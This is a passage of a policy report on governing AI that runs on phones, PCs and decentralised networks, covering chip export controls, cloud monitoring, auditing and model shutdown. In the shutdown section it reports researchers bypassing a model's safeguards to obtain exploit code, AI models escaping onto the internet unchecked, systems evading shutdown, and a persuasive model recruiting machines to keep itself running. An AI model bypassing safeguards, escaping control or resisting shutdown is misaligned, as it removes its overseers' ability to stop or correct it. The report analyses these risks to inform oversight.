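Fifty laptops match one H100 on paper, but they can't work together as a single chip. Suppose each laptop has 16 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 120 GB per second, and their owner wants to run a 70-billion-parameter model. At four bits per weight, the model takes up 35 GB, which is too much for one laptop but fits on an H100. The H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second allows up to 96 tokens per second for one user.

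About four of the laptops could hold the model between them. They would have to read their parts in turn, taking 0.29 seconds per token, so the group could produce at most 3.4 tokens per second before connection delays. Adding the other 46 laptops to the chain would not speed it up. Those laptops could form more groups to serve other people, but an H100 can also serve many people at once.

The laptops could read in parallel if they exchanged partial results within every layer of the model. H100s in the same server do this over links that carry up to 900 GB per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second is 72,000 times slower.

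The laptops compare much better when the model is small. Each could run its own copy of a 4-billion-parameter model at up to 60 tokens per second, or 3,000 in total, without communicating with the others. That would be more than enough for any of the text campaigns that Puri studied. Counting TPP therefore overstates what small chips can do together on a large model, but this matters little when they run many small jobs separately.

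TPP also leaves out memory. An Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory can hold models far too large for any gaming card, but it is much slower than an RTX 5090 at arithmetic, and its TPP is well below the 4,800 threshold. The controls therefore don't cover one of the best home machines for running a very large open-weight model.

BIS regulates memory in other ways. A third paragraph of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in data-centre chips, but phones, laptops and gaming cards use other kinds. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China and added a test of memory bandwidth. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, instead of presuming that it will refuse. Both limits are far above what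 any home device reaches.

### Gaming cards and China

Gaming cards are the consumer products closest to the export-control limit. Erich Grunewald examined them in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a May 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report describes consumer graphics processors as potential substitutes for data-centre chips, because some suit heavy computing work and most were exempt from the controls. Grunewald considered three scenarios in which a buyer stockpiles cards, and what AI capabilities each might make possible.

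The best gaming card at the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, was already over the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia had responded in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D for China, which has a TPP of about 4,700. The China version of the next generation, the RTX 5090 D, launched in January 2025 with a TPP of 4,750, about 30% less than the ordinary RTX 5090.

That reduction makes almost no difference to someone who runs a model at home. The first RTX 5090 D had the same 32 GB of memory and the same bandwidth as the ordinary card, so it could still generate at most 119 tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model. A second version, released in August 2025, has only 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second, which lowers the maximum to about 90 tokens per second. A Chinese owner of the newer card therefore has less room for large models and long conversations, but can still run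 a good model.

Stockpiling could matter more. Ten thousand RTX 5090 Ds have the same nominal performance as 3,000 H100s. Their small memories and slow connections would make them poorly suited to training a frontier model, but each could run its own copy of a mid-sized model. Intelligence agencies might notice a stockpile this large, as Aarne and Petrie expect, but they would not notice one person with one card.

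### Chips made to order

The rules come closer to affecting phones and laptops when their chips are made. Many companies design chips and pay a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. BIS tells these manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor they export is a data-centre chip covered by 3A090.a, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the manufacturers and the firms that package chips for them, not to shops that sell phones.

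If BIS has approved or authorised the designer, a data sheet with the chip's TPP and density is enough to overcome the presumption. Otherwise, the January 2025 text lets the manufacturer or an approved packaging firm certify that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A typical phone processor is under the limit with around 20 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. A large laptop or desktop chip could exceed the limit even though its buyers will never put it in a data centre.

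The November 2026 rule narrows these options for some designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. It is meant to stop companies in restricted countries from getting advanced chips made abroad, but it may also hinder a Chinese company that designs AI chips for edge devices. It should affect American designers of phone chips much less, since they can usually rely on their data sheets.

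### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud.

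Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

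Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the licensing threshold as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A data centre that starts providing this much computing power after it has bought the chips also needs a licence. One that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts to customers are exempt.

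The rule covers inference, since BIS says it wants to keep these chips from being used for the "training or running" of advanced models. But a limit of 760 H100s hinders training more than inference. At half their theoretical speed, the chips would need a little over four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they instead ran a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, each token would take about 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Even at a tenth of their theoretical speed, they could produce about 160 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 each for 16 million people. A company might also be able to rent fewer chips at each of several unlinked data centres.

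The remote-access rule does not cover phones and laptops, because they are not data centres, their processors do not come under 3A090, and their owners don't rent computing power. The rule also appears not to cover a data centre filled with RTX 5090 Ds, because it counts only chips that come under 3A090 and those cards score just below the limit.

The rule's second part affects some local inference on company servers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement depends on the destination rather than the amount of computing power. A Brazilian hospital would apparently need a licence for a server with eight H100s, although the server's TPP is only about 1% of the remote-access threshold. The most powerful gaming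 cards might need one too, unless an exception applies.

Organisations in these countries can still use small models on ordinary PCs without permission. The new requirement may give them another reason to do so, or to buy Chinese chips. Gomes warns of this kind of shift to hardware that is harder to monitor, but it is too soon to know whether it will happen.

The same document formally abolished the American export control on model weights, which had never been enforced. American export law is now stricter about renting chips but no longer has a rule on sending weights abroad.

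### What the smuggling cases show

Export controls work only if exporters obey them or governments catch those who don't. Ansari argues that the chip controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments diverted through other countries, and stop buyers from renting chips or combining weaker ones, but do not give officials the means to do so.

In one large case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the businessman and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China describes one order in the court documents, of 2,400 chips for $55.6 million. At that price, about $23,000 per chip, $160 million would have bought roughly 6,900 chips, with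 a combined computing power about nine times the threshold at which the remote-access rule now applies.

More cases followed. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of the owner of a California technology company. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced an expanded indictment over servers with Nvidia chips that they allege went to China, some of them for Megaspeed and its customers. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports charges against one new defendant and two whom prosecutors had charged in March. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

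Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, finds a common method in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. The $974 million total is approximate and comes from a small news site, but the method explains why BIS now requires licences for several countries in the region.

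People draw opposite conclusions from such cases. The prosecutions show that smugglers can move thousands of chips before anyone stops them, and the total excludes shipments that authorities never discover. The cases also show that large orders leave invoices, bank transfers and shipping records for investigators to follow. Smugglers have to pay brokers and risk prison, which probably makes chips more expensive and scarcer in China.

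The same evidence suggests more clearly that export controls are weak for small devices. All these cases involve data-centre chips or servers, often in orders worth millions of dollars. A gaming card fits in a suitcase, and its buyer may need only one. Location checks might help find a missing server, but BIS could not realistically investigate every traveller with a graphics card.

### Whether chip limits have limited the use of models

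The evidence that export controls have slowed Chinese developers is stronger than the evidence that they have reduced the use of AI. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that Chinese firms would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said "Money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on chip shipments instead. DeepSeek had reasons to complain about the bans, but little to gain from admitting to investors that it was short of chips.

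Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues instead that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Kimi K3 is close to the leading American models, which supports this argument, at least for open-weight models. Both arguments could be right, since Chinese developers might have been further ahead without the controls.

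A chip shortage should limit hosted services more than local inference. A company with too few chips has to restrict how many people use its service, charge more, or offer a weaker model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware. Chip controls may encourage Chinese companies to publish weights, although these companies also have commercial reasons to do so.

Changes in American policy also make the effect harder to measure. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed in January 2026 caps shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires a laboratory to test the chips before export, and buyers to screen their customers for unauthorised remote access. If more Chinese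 people use hosted AI after such sales, that would suggest that the shortage had held them back, but it would not show whether anyone had stopped using a model on a phone or PC.

### What it would take to cover small devices

To control the laptop processor in the table, BIS would have to remove the exemption for products not meant for data centres and lower its threshold to a TPP of 320. Many phones would then need licences too. China assembles most of the world's phones and laptops, so American companies would need permission to send processors to the factories that build their own products. The rule would also not cover a person who buys a laptop in the United States and misuses a model there, since no export takes place.

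A narrower change would remove the exemption but keep the lowest threshold at a TPP of 1,600. This would cover the RTX 5070 Ti, which has a TPP of about 2,800 and a high performance density. The cheaper RTX 5060 Ti has a TPP of about 1,520, so it would stay just below the threshold, although Knoop and Holtmann found it good value for running models on short requests. Nvidia could also design new cards to fall just below 1,600, as it did with the 4,800 threshold, and give them as much memory as the rules allowed.

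## What can still be monitored and audited

A government that cannot control who owns a capable device may still want to know what people do with it. For models in data centres, it can get much of this information from cloud companies, which keep customer records for their own purposes. Outsiders can get almost no such records from a home PC, but they can still test the model and question organisations that have a duty to answer.

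### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that rent out computing power could help enforce AI rules by protecting models from theft, recording how much computing each customer uses, verifying that customers are doing what they declared, and cutting off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to prevent money laundering.

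Keeping records is the easy part of monitoring, because cloud companies already need them for billing. They collect each customer's name and payment details and count the hours for which the customer uses each chip. The customer can hardly falsify these hours, though the name may be false. Six interviews with providers suggested that they often also measure how heavily the chips are used and how much traffic passes between machines, to improve their services.

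From these measurements, a provider can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate the number of operations. It normally can't see which model a customer runs or what the customer asks it, because cloud companies design their systems to keep customers' code and data private. So although a provider can easily close an account, it can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's work.

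These limits apply to companies that rent out machines. A company that sells access to a finished model receives the requests, so it can know far more. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their proposal, though they think similar duties could apply if governments wanted to regulate these services.

Self-reporting is less reliable when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does, because the company would have to report its own violations. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and sending inspectors. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

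### One request in the cloud and at home

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write an email that appears to come from a bank's fraud department. The service receives the request from an account and internet address, notes the time, counts the tokens and may check the text with a filter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the earlier paper on chip mechanisms, reports that OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, although some customers can arrange for it to store nothing. Google's cloud service, it reports, has a standard period of 90 days and a separate 60-day rule for certain powerful models. If the company notices a pattern of abuse, it can slow, suspend or close the account.

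The same person could load an open-weight model on a PC, type the same request, and get the email without anyone else knowing.

| Record | Hosted service | Home PC |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Account, payment details and internet address | None |
| When, and how much | Time and token count of each request | None, apart from electricity use that looks like gaming |
| The request and the answer | Often in a log for weeks or months | A chat history if the program saves one, which the owner can delete |
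| Warnings from a filter | The company can keep them | None, unless the owner installs a filter |
| Which model answered | The company knows | A file on the owner's drive |
| Tools the model used | The company can log each call | Websites may record a visit without knowing that a model made it |

A site such as Hugging Face can record which IP address downloaded a model. These records don't show what the person did with the model, and they don't cover copies that people get from each other.

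The police could still solve a phishing fraud committed with an AI model on a home PC, because most of the evidence would come from the email provider, the victim's bank and the PC itself if they seized it. They would mainly lose the early warning. A hosted service might notice an account writing hundreds of fake bank emails before anyone has lost money, but with a home PC, the first sign is likely to be a suspicious email or a victim's complaint.

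Decentralised inference networks fall somewhere in between, because each member's machine could keep records of its own part of the work. Ansari expects one country's rules to lose much of their effect when the machines are spread across several countries.

### Know-your-customer rules

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States require cloud companies to identify any customer who rents enough compute to train a frontier model. The company would check the customer's registration, its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the compute was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of this compute threshold would leave time to finish the checks. The threshold could start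 at the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023.

Reporting rules can be ignored or evaded, as they were in American banking. Regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly split its work between cloud companies. The companies could find shared customers using private set intersection, which reveals only the names that appear on both companies' customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

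Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover inference, and they concede that it would also miss some specialised models that need little compute but already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They think lowering the threshold to include every model would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful.

Caputo suggests monitoring inference compute. If cloud companies did this by tracking large spending on inference, they might notice a customer who runs thousands of agents, but they would notice only very large users. At $1 per million tokens, a customer who spends $1 million in a month buys a trillion tokens. A home PC writing 100 tokens per second would need more than 300 years to produce that many.

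### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari examines 20 mechanisms governments could use if they regulated inference as well as training: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcement. The paper rates how close each is to practical use on the same four-point scale as the earlier paper.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying customers, filtering answers, limiting requests, suspending access |
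| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Attested inference in a TEE |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proofs of inference, a certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | Nobody has put it into production | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The 15 in the top row are less complete than the label suggests. Reports on what a model can do count as currently deployable, for example, but outsiders have to trust the developer to report results honestly. The services also do the same task differently. OpenAI offers a separate program that customers can use to check text, while Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. A law that required "output filtering" would therefore mean something different at each company.

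Ansari then rates each mechanism against people who try to evade it, according to their resources and role. They may be the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, a user, or someone who fine-tunes it. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and only attestation in a TEE, signed records of the model's tool use and limits on the number of requests give partial protection.

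A state defeats most of the mechanisms by running the model on its own machines, where no outside company applies the logs, filters and limits. Anyone with an open-weight model and a gaming graphics card can do the same. Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources, but notes that they fail once the deployer can host the model independently. A hobbyist at home already does this, and is also the user and perhaps the fine-tuner.

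Fine-tuning makes less difference to a hosted model, because it can't remove a filter or a limit that a cloud company applies from outside.

The study has several limits. Its evidence comes from the documents of four cloud vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2026, and Ansari searched these by keyword instead of reading them in full (Amazon's user guide alone has about 4,800 pages). A second person re-rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed on five, but nobody checked the ratings against different adversaries. Ansari also treats local inference as a gap in coverage instead of rating it separately, and suggests falling back on controls in the chips, few of which exist yet on consumer devices.

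### Evidence from the device itself

A device can still produce good evidence if its owner wants it to. For example, a hospital that uses a local model to draft reports on X-rays might have to show an inspector that it uses only an approved version.

One option is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). *AgenTEE* (2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents on edge devices with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. It places the agent's control software, the program that runs the model and any components from other companies in separate, isolated virtual machines, so a hospital, for example, does not have to trust another company's component with everything on the device. Each virtual machine can attest to what it is running. The protection added less than 5.15% to the running time of ordinary programs on the same device. A phone that generates 35 tokens per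 second would still generate about 33, so speed should not be a serious obstacle on devices with suitable processors.

This shows which software is running, but not which model wrote a particular report. To show that, the device could issue a certificate with each report. It would hash the X-ray, the model's weights and the report, then sign the three hashes with a key that stays inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). An inspector with the X-ray and the report could recompute their hashes and compare the hash of the weights with the approved model's. The weights could stay secret. Ansari found no commercial service that issues such certificates.

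The inspector could check a random sample of reports instead of all of them. If the hospital had written 1% of its reports with an unapproved model, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of including at least one of them. The inspector should draw the sample from patients' files, because the device's own log would not include reports written on another machine.

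Cryptographic proofs of inference could also let an inspector check a device's computation without trusting its hardware. The device turns the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it solved them correctly. Checking the proof is much faster than running the model and reveals nothing about the weights. If the proof also hides the input, such as an X-ray, the inspector need not see any patient data.

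These proofs are still slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 300 sampled reports would take about 75 hours. A hospital might accept that once a year, but nobody would accept proofs this slow for every answer on a phone. Newer systems reduce the work by proving only selected parts of the computation, but Ansari judged in September that the overhead for frontier models was still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

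Both methods depend on the owner's cooperation, so they mainly suit hospitals, banks and government offices, which can lose a licence or a contract if they refuse an inspection.

### Auditing the model instead of its use

Examining an open-weight model is easier than finding out how people use it. Anyone can download the weights and test them without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model near the frontier. An auditor of a hosted model depends on the access the company allows, and may not know if the company later changes the model.

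An audit of a downloaded model file also applies to every identical copy. The auditor can publish the file's hash with the results, and any owner can check whether their copy matches. One audit could therefore inform millions of people without anyone monitoring their devices.

Many copies, however, are not identical. Quantising a model changes its hash even if its behaviour hardly changes, and so does fine-tuning it to remove every safeguard. An inspector cannot tell from the hash which of these happened. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several developers in different countries. Any of these developers could add a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase, and it may be hard to work out who was responsible.

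Auditors could focus on the most downloaded versions. They would miss versions that circulate privately, and download counts are weak evidence of how many people use a model or for what. Casper and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem in the field to trace where models come from and how they spread.

An auditor would need the manufacturer's help to examine a model built into a phone. A regulator could ask Apple, for example, for the weights and the software around them. It would have to repeat the audit after major updates, but that is still far more practical than inspecting individual phones.

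### What the European thresholds cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce these risks, and report serious incidents. Regulators can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities justify it. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumes" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a clear place to start.

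The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

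The table applies these thresholds to four invented models that can generate text, including the phone and PC models from the earlier example on China's export rules. It uses the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training operations | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Not a general-purpose model |
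| 4 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | General-purpose, with basic duties |
| 30 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | General-purpose, with basic duties |
| 30 billion parameters, 60 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

Most models for phones and PCs would therefore avoid the strictest duties, even if they were as capable as a model that was subject to them a few years earlier. Ansari notes that the threshold also ignores inference. The Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover the gains from reasoning.

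People who modify a model are even less likely to have duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally count as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Removing its safety training with 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or nearly 70 million times less.

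This rule sensibly spares thousands of hobbyists and small firms from paperwork meant for large developers. But it is based on how much work went into a change, and a very small change can matter most for safety. The original developer's duties do not solve this problem, because the developer may never learn that the modified version exists.

The Act also regulates particular uses, whatever the model's size. A school that used the 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop to decide which applicants to admit would have duties as a deployer. People who use the model for purely personal purposes are exempt from those duties. The regulator would still have to find out about the school, probably through a complaint from an applicant or staff member.

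### Privacy and monitoring on devices

A government could try to recover the missing records by requiring software on every device to monitor what people ask their models. Ansari considers this closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow enough detail for it to work. Such monitoring would also remove one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

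Records that a company collects for one purpose can also be used for another. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A person whose requests never leave the device avoids this risk, unless a monitoring rule requires similar records.

False alarms would be a problem even if everyone trusted the government. Suppose 100 million devices each handled 20 requests a day, and the software wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. That would produce two million false alarms a day. If one request in ten million were truly dangerous, there would be 200 dangerous requests a day, and even if the software caught them all, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Human reviewers would then have to read many innocent people's private requests.

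Supporters of monitoring can reply that the device could check requests itself and report only the most serious matches. This would keep people from reading most requests, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious, and a later government could add political topics to the list. PC owners could also remove the software or run the model on an older machine, so the monitoring would mainly affect people who had no reason to avoid it.

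Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection to their proposal by limiting it to the few companies that use enormous amounts of compute. Data protection law is also less strict about information on companies than on individuals. This is a fairly convincing defence of monitoring in data centres, but it can't justify monitoring every phone. It suggests a reasonable limit for local inference would be to inspect organisations that use models to make decisions about other people, and to require a warrant to inspect anyone else.

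Drug regulators cannot see how patients take their medicines, so they collect reports of side effects and look for patterns. Ansari suggests a similar system for AI models already in use, run by the regulator instead of the provider. Ansari also borrows from aviation the idea of separating such reports from legal blame, so that people are more willing to admit mistakes. Hospitals, banks and schools could report what went wrong even if the model ran on a laptop, but only after some harm had happened.

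## Whether a model running on many devices can be shut down

Whether a regulator can quickly stop a dangerous model depends mostly on who holds the weights. A company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but once other people have downloaded the weights, nobody can reliably shut down their copies.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|
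| On the developer's or a cloud partner's servers | The developer, by choice or under a government order | Hours | For every customer, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Built into a phone or car | The manufacturer, by software update | Days to months | On every device that installs the update |
| On private machines, from a public download | Each owner | No predictable time | Hosting sites can slow new copies, but existing ones remain |
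| Across a decentralised inference network | Enough members acting together | As fast as they agree | Only if the network loses a part of the model that nobody can replace |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

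Khawam explains that the letter required a licence to export the models to any foreign person. The letter therefore treated using a hosted model as an export, which China's draft rules would not do.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Claude's landing page showed one of the models as unavailable within hours. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic's less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

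The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same code. The company has an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the shutdown did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7, one of the models Anthropic tested, whose Chinese developer had received no such letter.

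Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but also flags harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing.

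The developer of a hosted model can therefore stop it, or repair it for every user at once, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on a US congressman's website, points to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and operated on the internet unchecked for four days. AI companies are building ways to stop models in such emergencies, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system that tries to evade them.

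### Models that a manufacturer can update

In December 2024 the BBC complained about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise notifications. One summary had made it look as if the BBC had reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. About six weeks later, Apple released iOS 18.3, which turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. The model, which ran on the phone, stayed there and continued to summarise other notifications. A manufacturer can thus withdraw one use of a model without deleting the model, but this is hard to do with weights that the manufacturer doesn't manage.

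A phone that stays offline never receives the update, so it keeps running the old version. Many connected phones take a while to install it. Suppose 100 million phones have a faulty model, and each day 10% of the phones that still have it install the update. After a week about 48 million would still have the fault, and after 30 days about 4 million. The last few million would probably take longer than this calculation suggests, because some owners would have turned updates off and some phones would be too old to receive them.

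This delay matters little if the problem is a misleading news summary. It would matter more if the model helped people do something dangerous, since the people who most wanted to keep it could refuse the update. A manufacturer could prevent that by making the model stop working unless the device checked in every few weeks, much like an expiring chip licence. But clinics with unreliable connections, which have some of the best reasons to run a model locally, would then lose the model if they were offline when a check-in was due.

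App stores give manufacturers less control. Removing an app from the store normally prevents new downloads but leaves the app on phones that already have it. If the app stores its model on the phone and needs no server, it can keep working for years.

### Open weights after their removal

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published an open-weight model, WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had launched WizardLM 2 almost as Microsoft withdrew it, and was still inviting people to try it afterwards.

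A popular model can spread widely within a few hours. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month, an average of over 4,000 an hour. At that rate, a model removed six hours after publication would already have about 25,000 downloads. Some of those would be repeats by the same users or automated systems, but someone could redistribute the model from a single surviving copy.

The licence can make recall harder still. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes an image model with 4 billion parameters that Microsoft released in July under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. The original has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A user then posted an archived copy there, on a page also called *Mage-Flow*, and cited the licence as permission. The user does not explain why the original disappeared. Microsoft would have little legal basis for demanding the copy's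 removal.

Removing a model from a hosting site can also interrupt people who still have the file. In the forum thread *Page 404 for huggingface.co/facebook/bart-large-mnli*, one user reported that an old program stopped working when some of Meta's models temporarily vanished from Hugging Face. The program ran again once the user disconnected from the internet, apparently because it then used the local copy instead of looking for the model online. A removal could therefore cause an outage for a business whose software downloads its model each time, but anyone determined to keep a model can do so by saving a copy.

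The largest documented removal was of image models. In May 2025 the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had made nonconsensual sexual images with many of these models. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models before they were deleted. By July they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

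The uploaders gave the models generic names such as "Test model", so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. They also built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by name, old address or hash, and follow a link to the new copy.

The ban seems to have had some effect. Hugging Face had copies of at most a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, although the archivists were still working and may have kept others elsewhere. Anyone who wanted a deleted model now had to know about the special website. Hugging Face could have used the deleted models' hashes to block exact copies, but uploaders could have evaded the block by changing a single byte.

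Removal therefore works best against casual users, who will mostly use whichever model is easy to find. They may also abandon an old model when a better one appears, but someone who wants a model because it has no safeguards doesn't have that reason to replace it.

### The No-Off Problem

A decentralised inference network raises a different difficulty, because no member runs the whole model. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers networks in which many people train a model together and earn a share in it according to the computing power they contribute. Each machine holds part of the finished model, and several machines hold the same part. Members can use the model or sell access to it. Long works at Pluralis Research, which is developing this kind of network, but still calls the inability to switch such networks off their most significant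 long-term risk.

According to the argument, a few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model running on a network continues as long as the remaining machines can hold all of it. Members who earn money from the model will be reluctant to leave, and the earnings will attract new members to replace any who do. Long adds that a model good at influencing people could persuade them to contribute more machines, even if it were not conscious and had no goals of its own. To stop the model, the members would have to withdraw their machines within a short time.

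A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose a network splits a model into 12 parts and 20 machines hold each part, making 240 machines in all. The model stops if all 20 holders of any one part leave. If each owner independently leaves with probability *q*, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − *q*<sup>20</sup>)<sup>12</sup>

If half the owners leave, the chance of stopping the model is about one in 87,000. If 90% leave at once, the chance rises to 79%. But if 90% leave over several weeks, the others can copy each part of the model before the last machine holding it leaves, and the 24 remaining machines could still hold two full copies.

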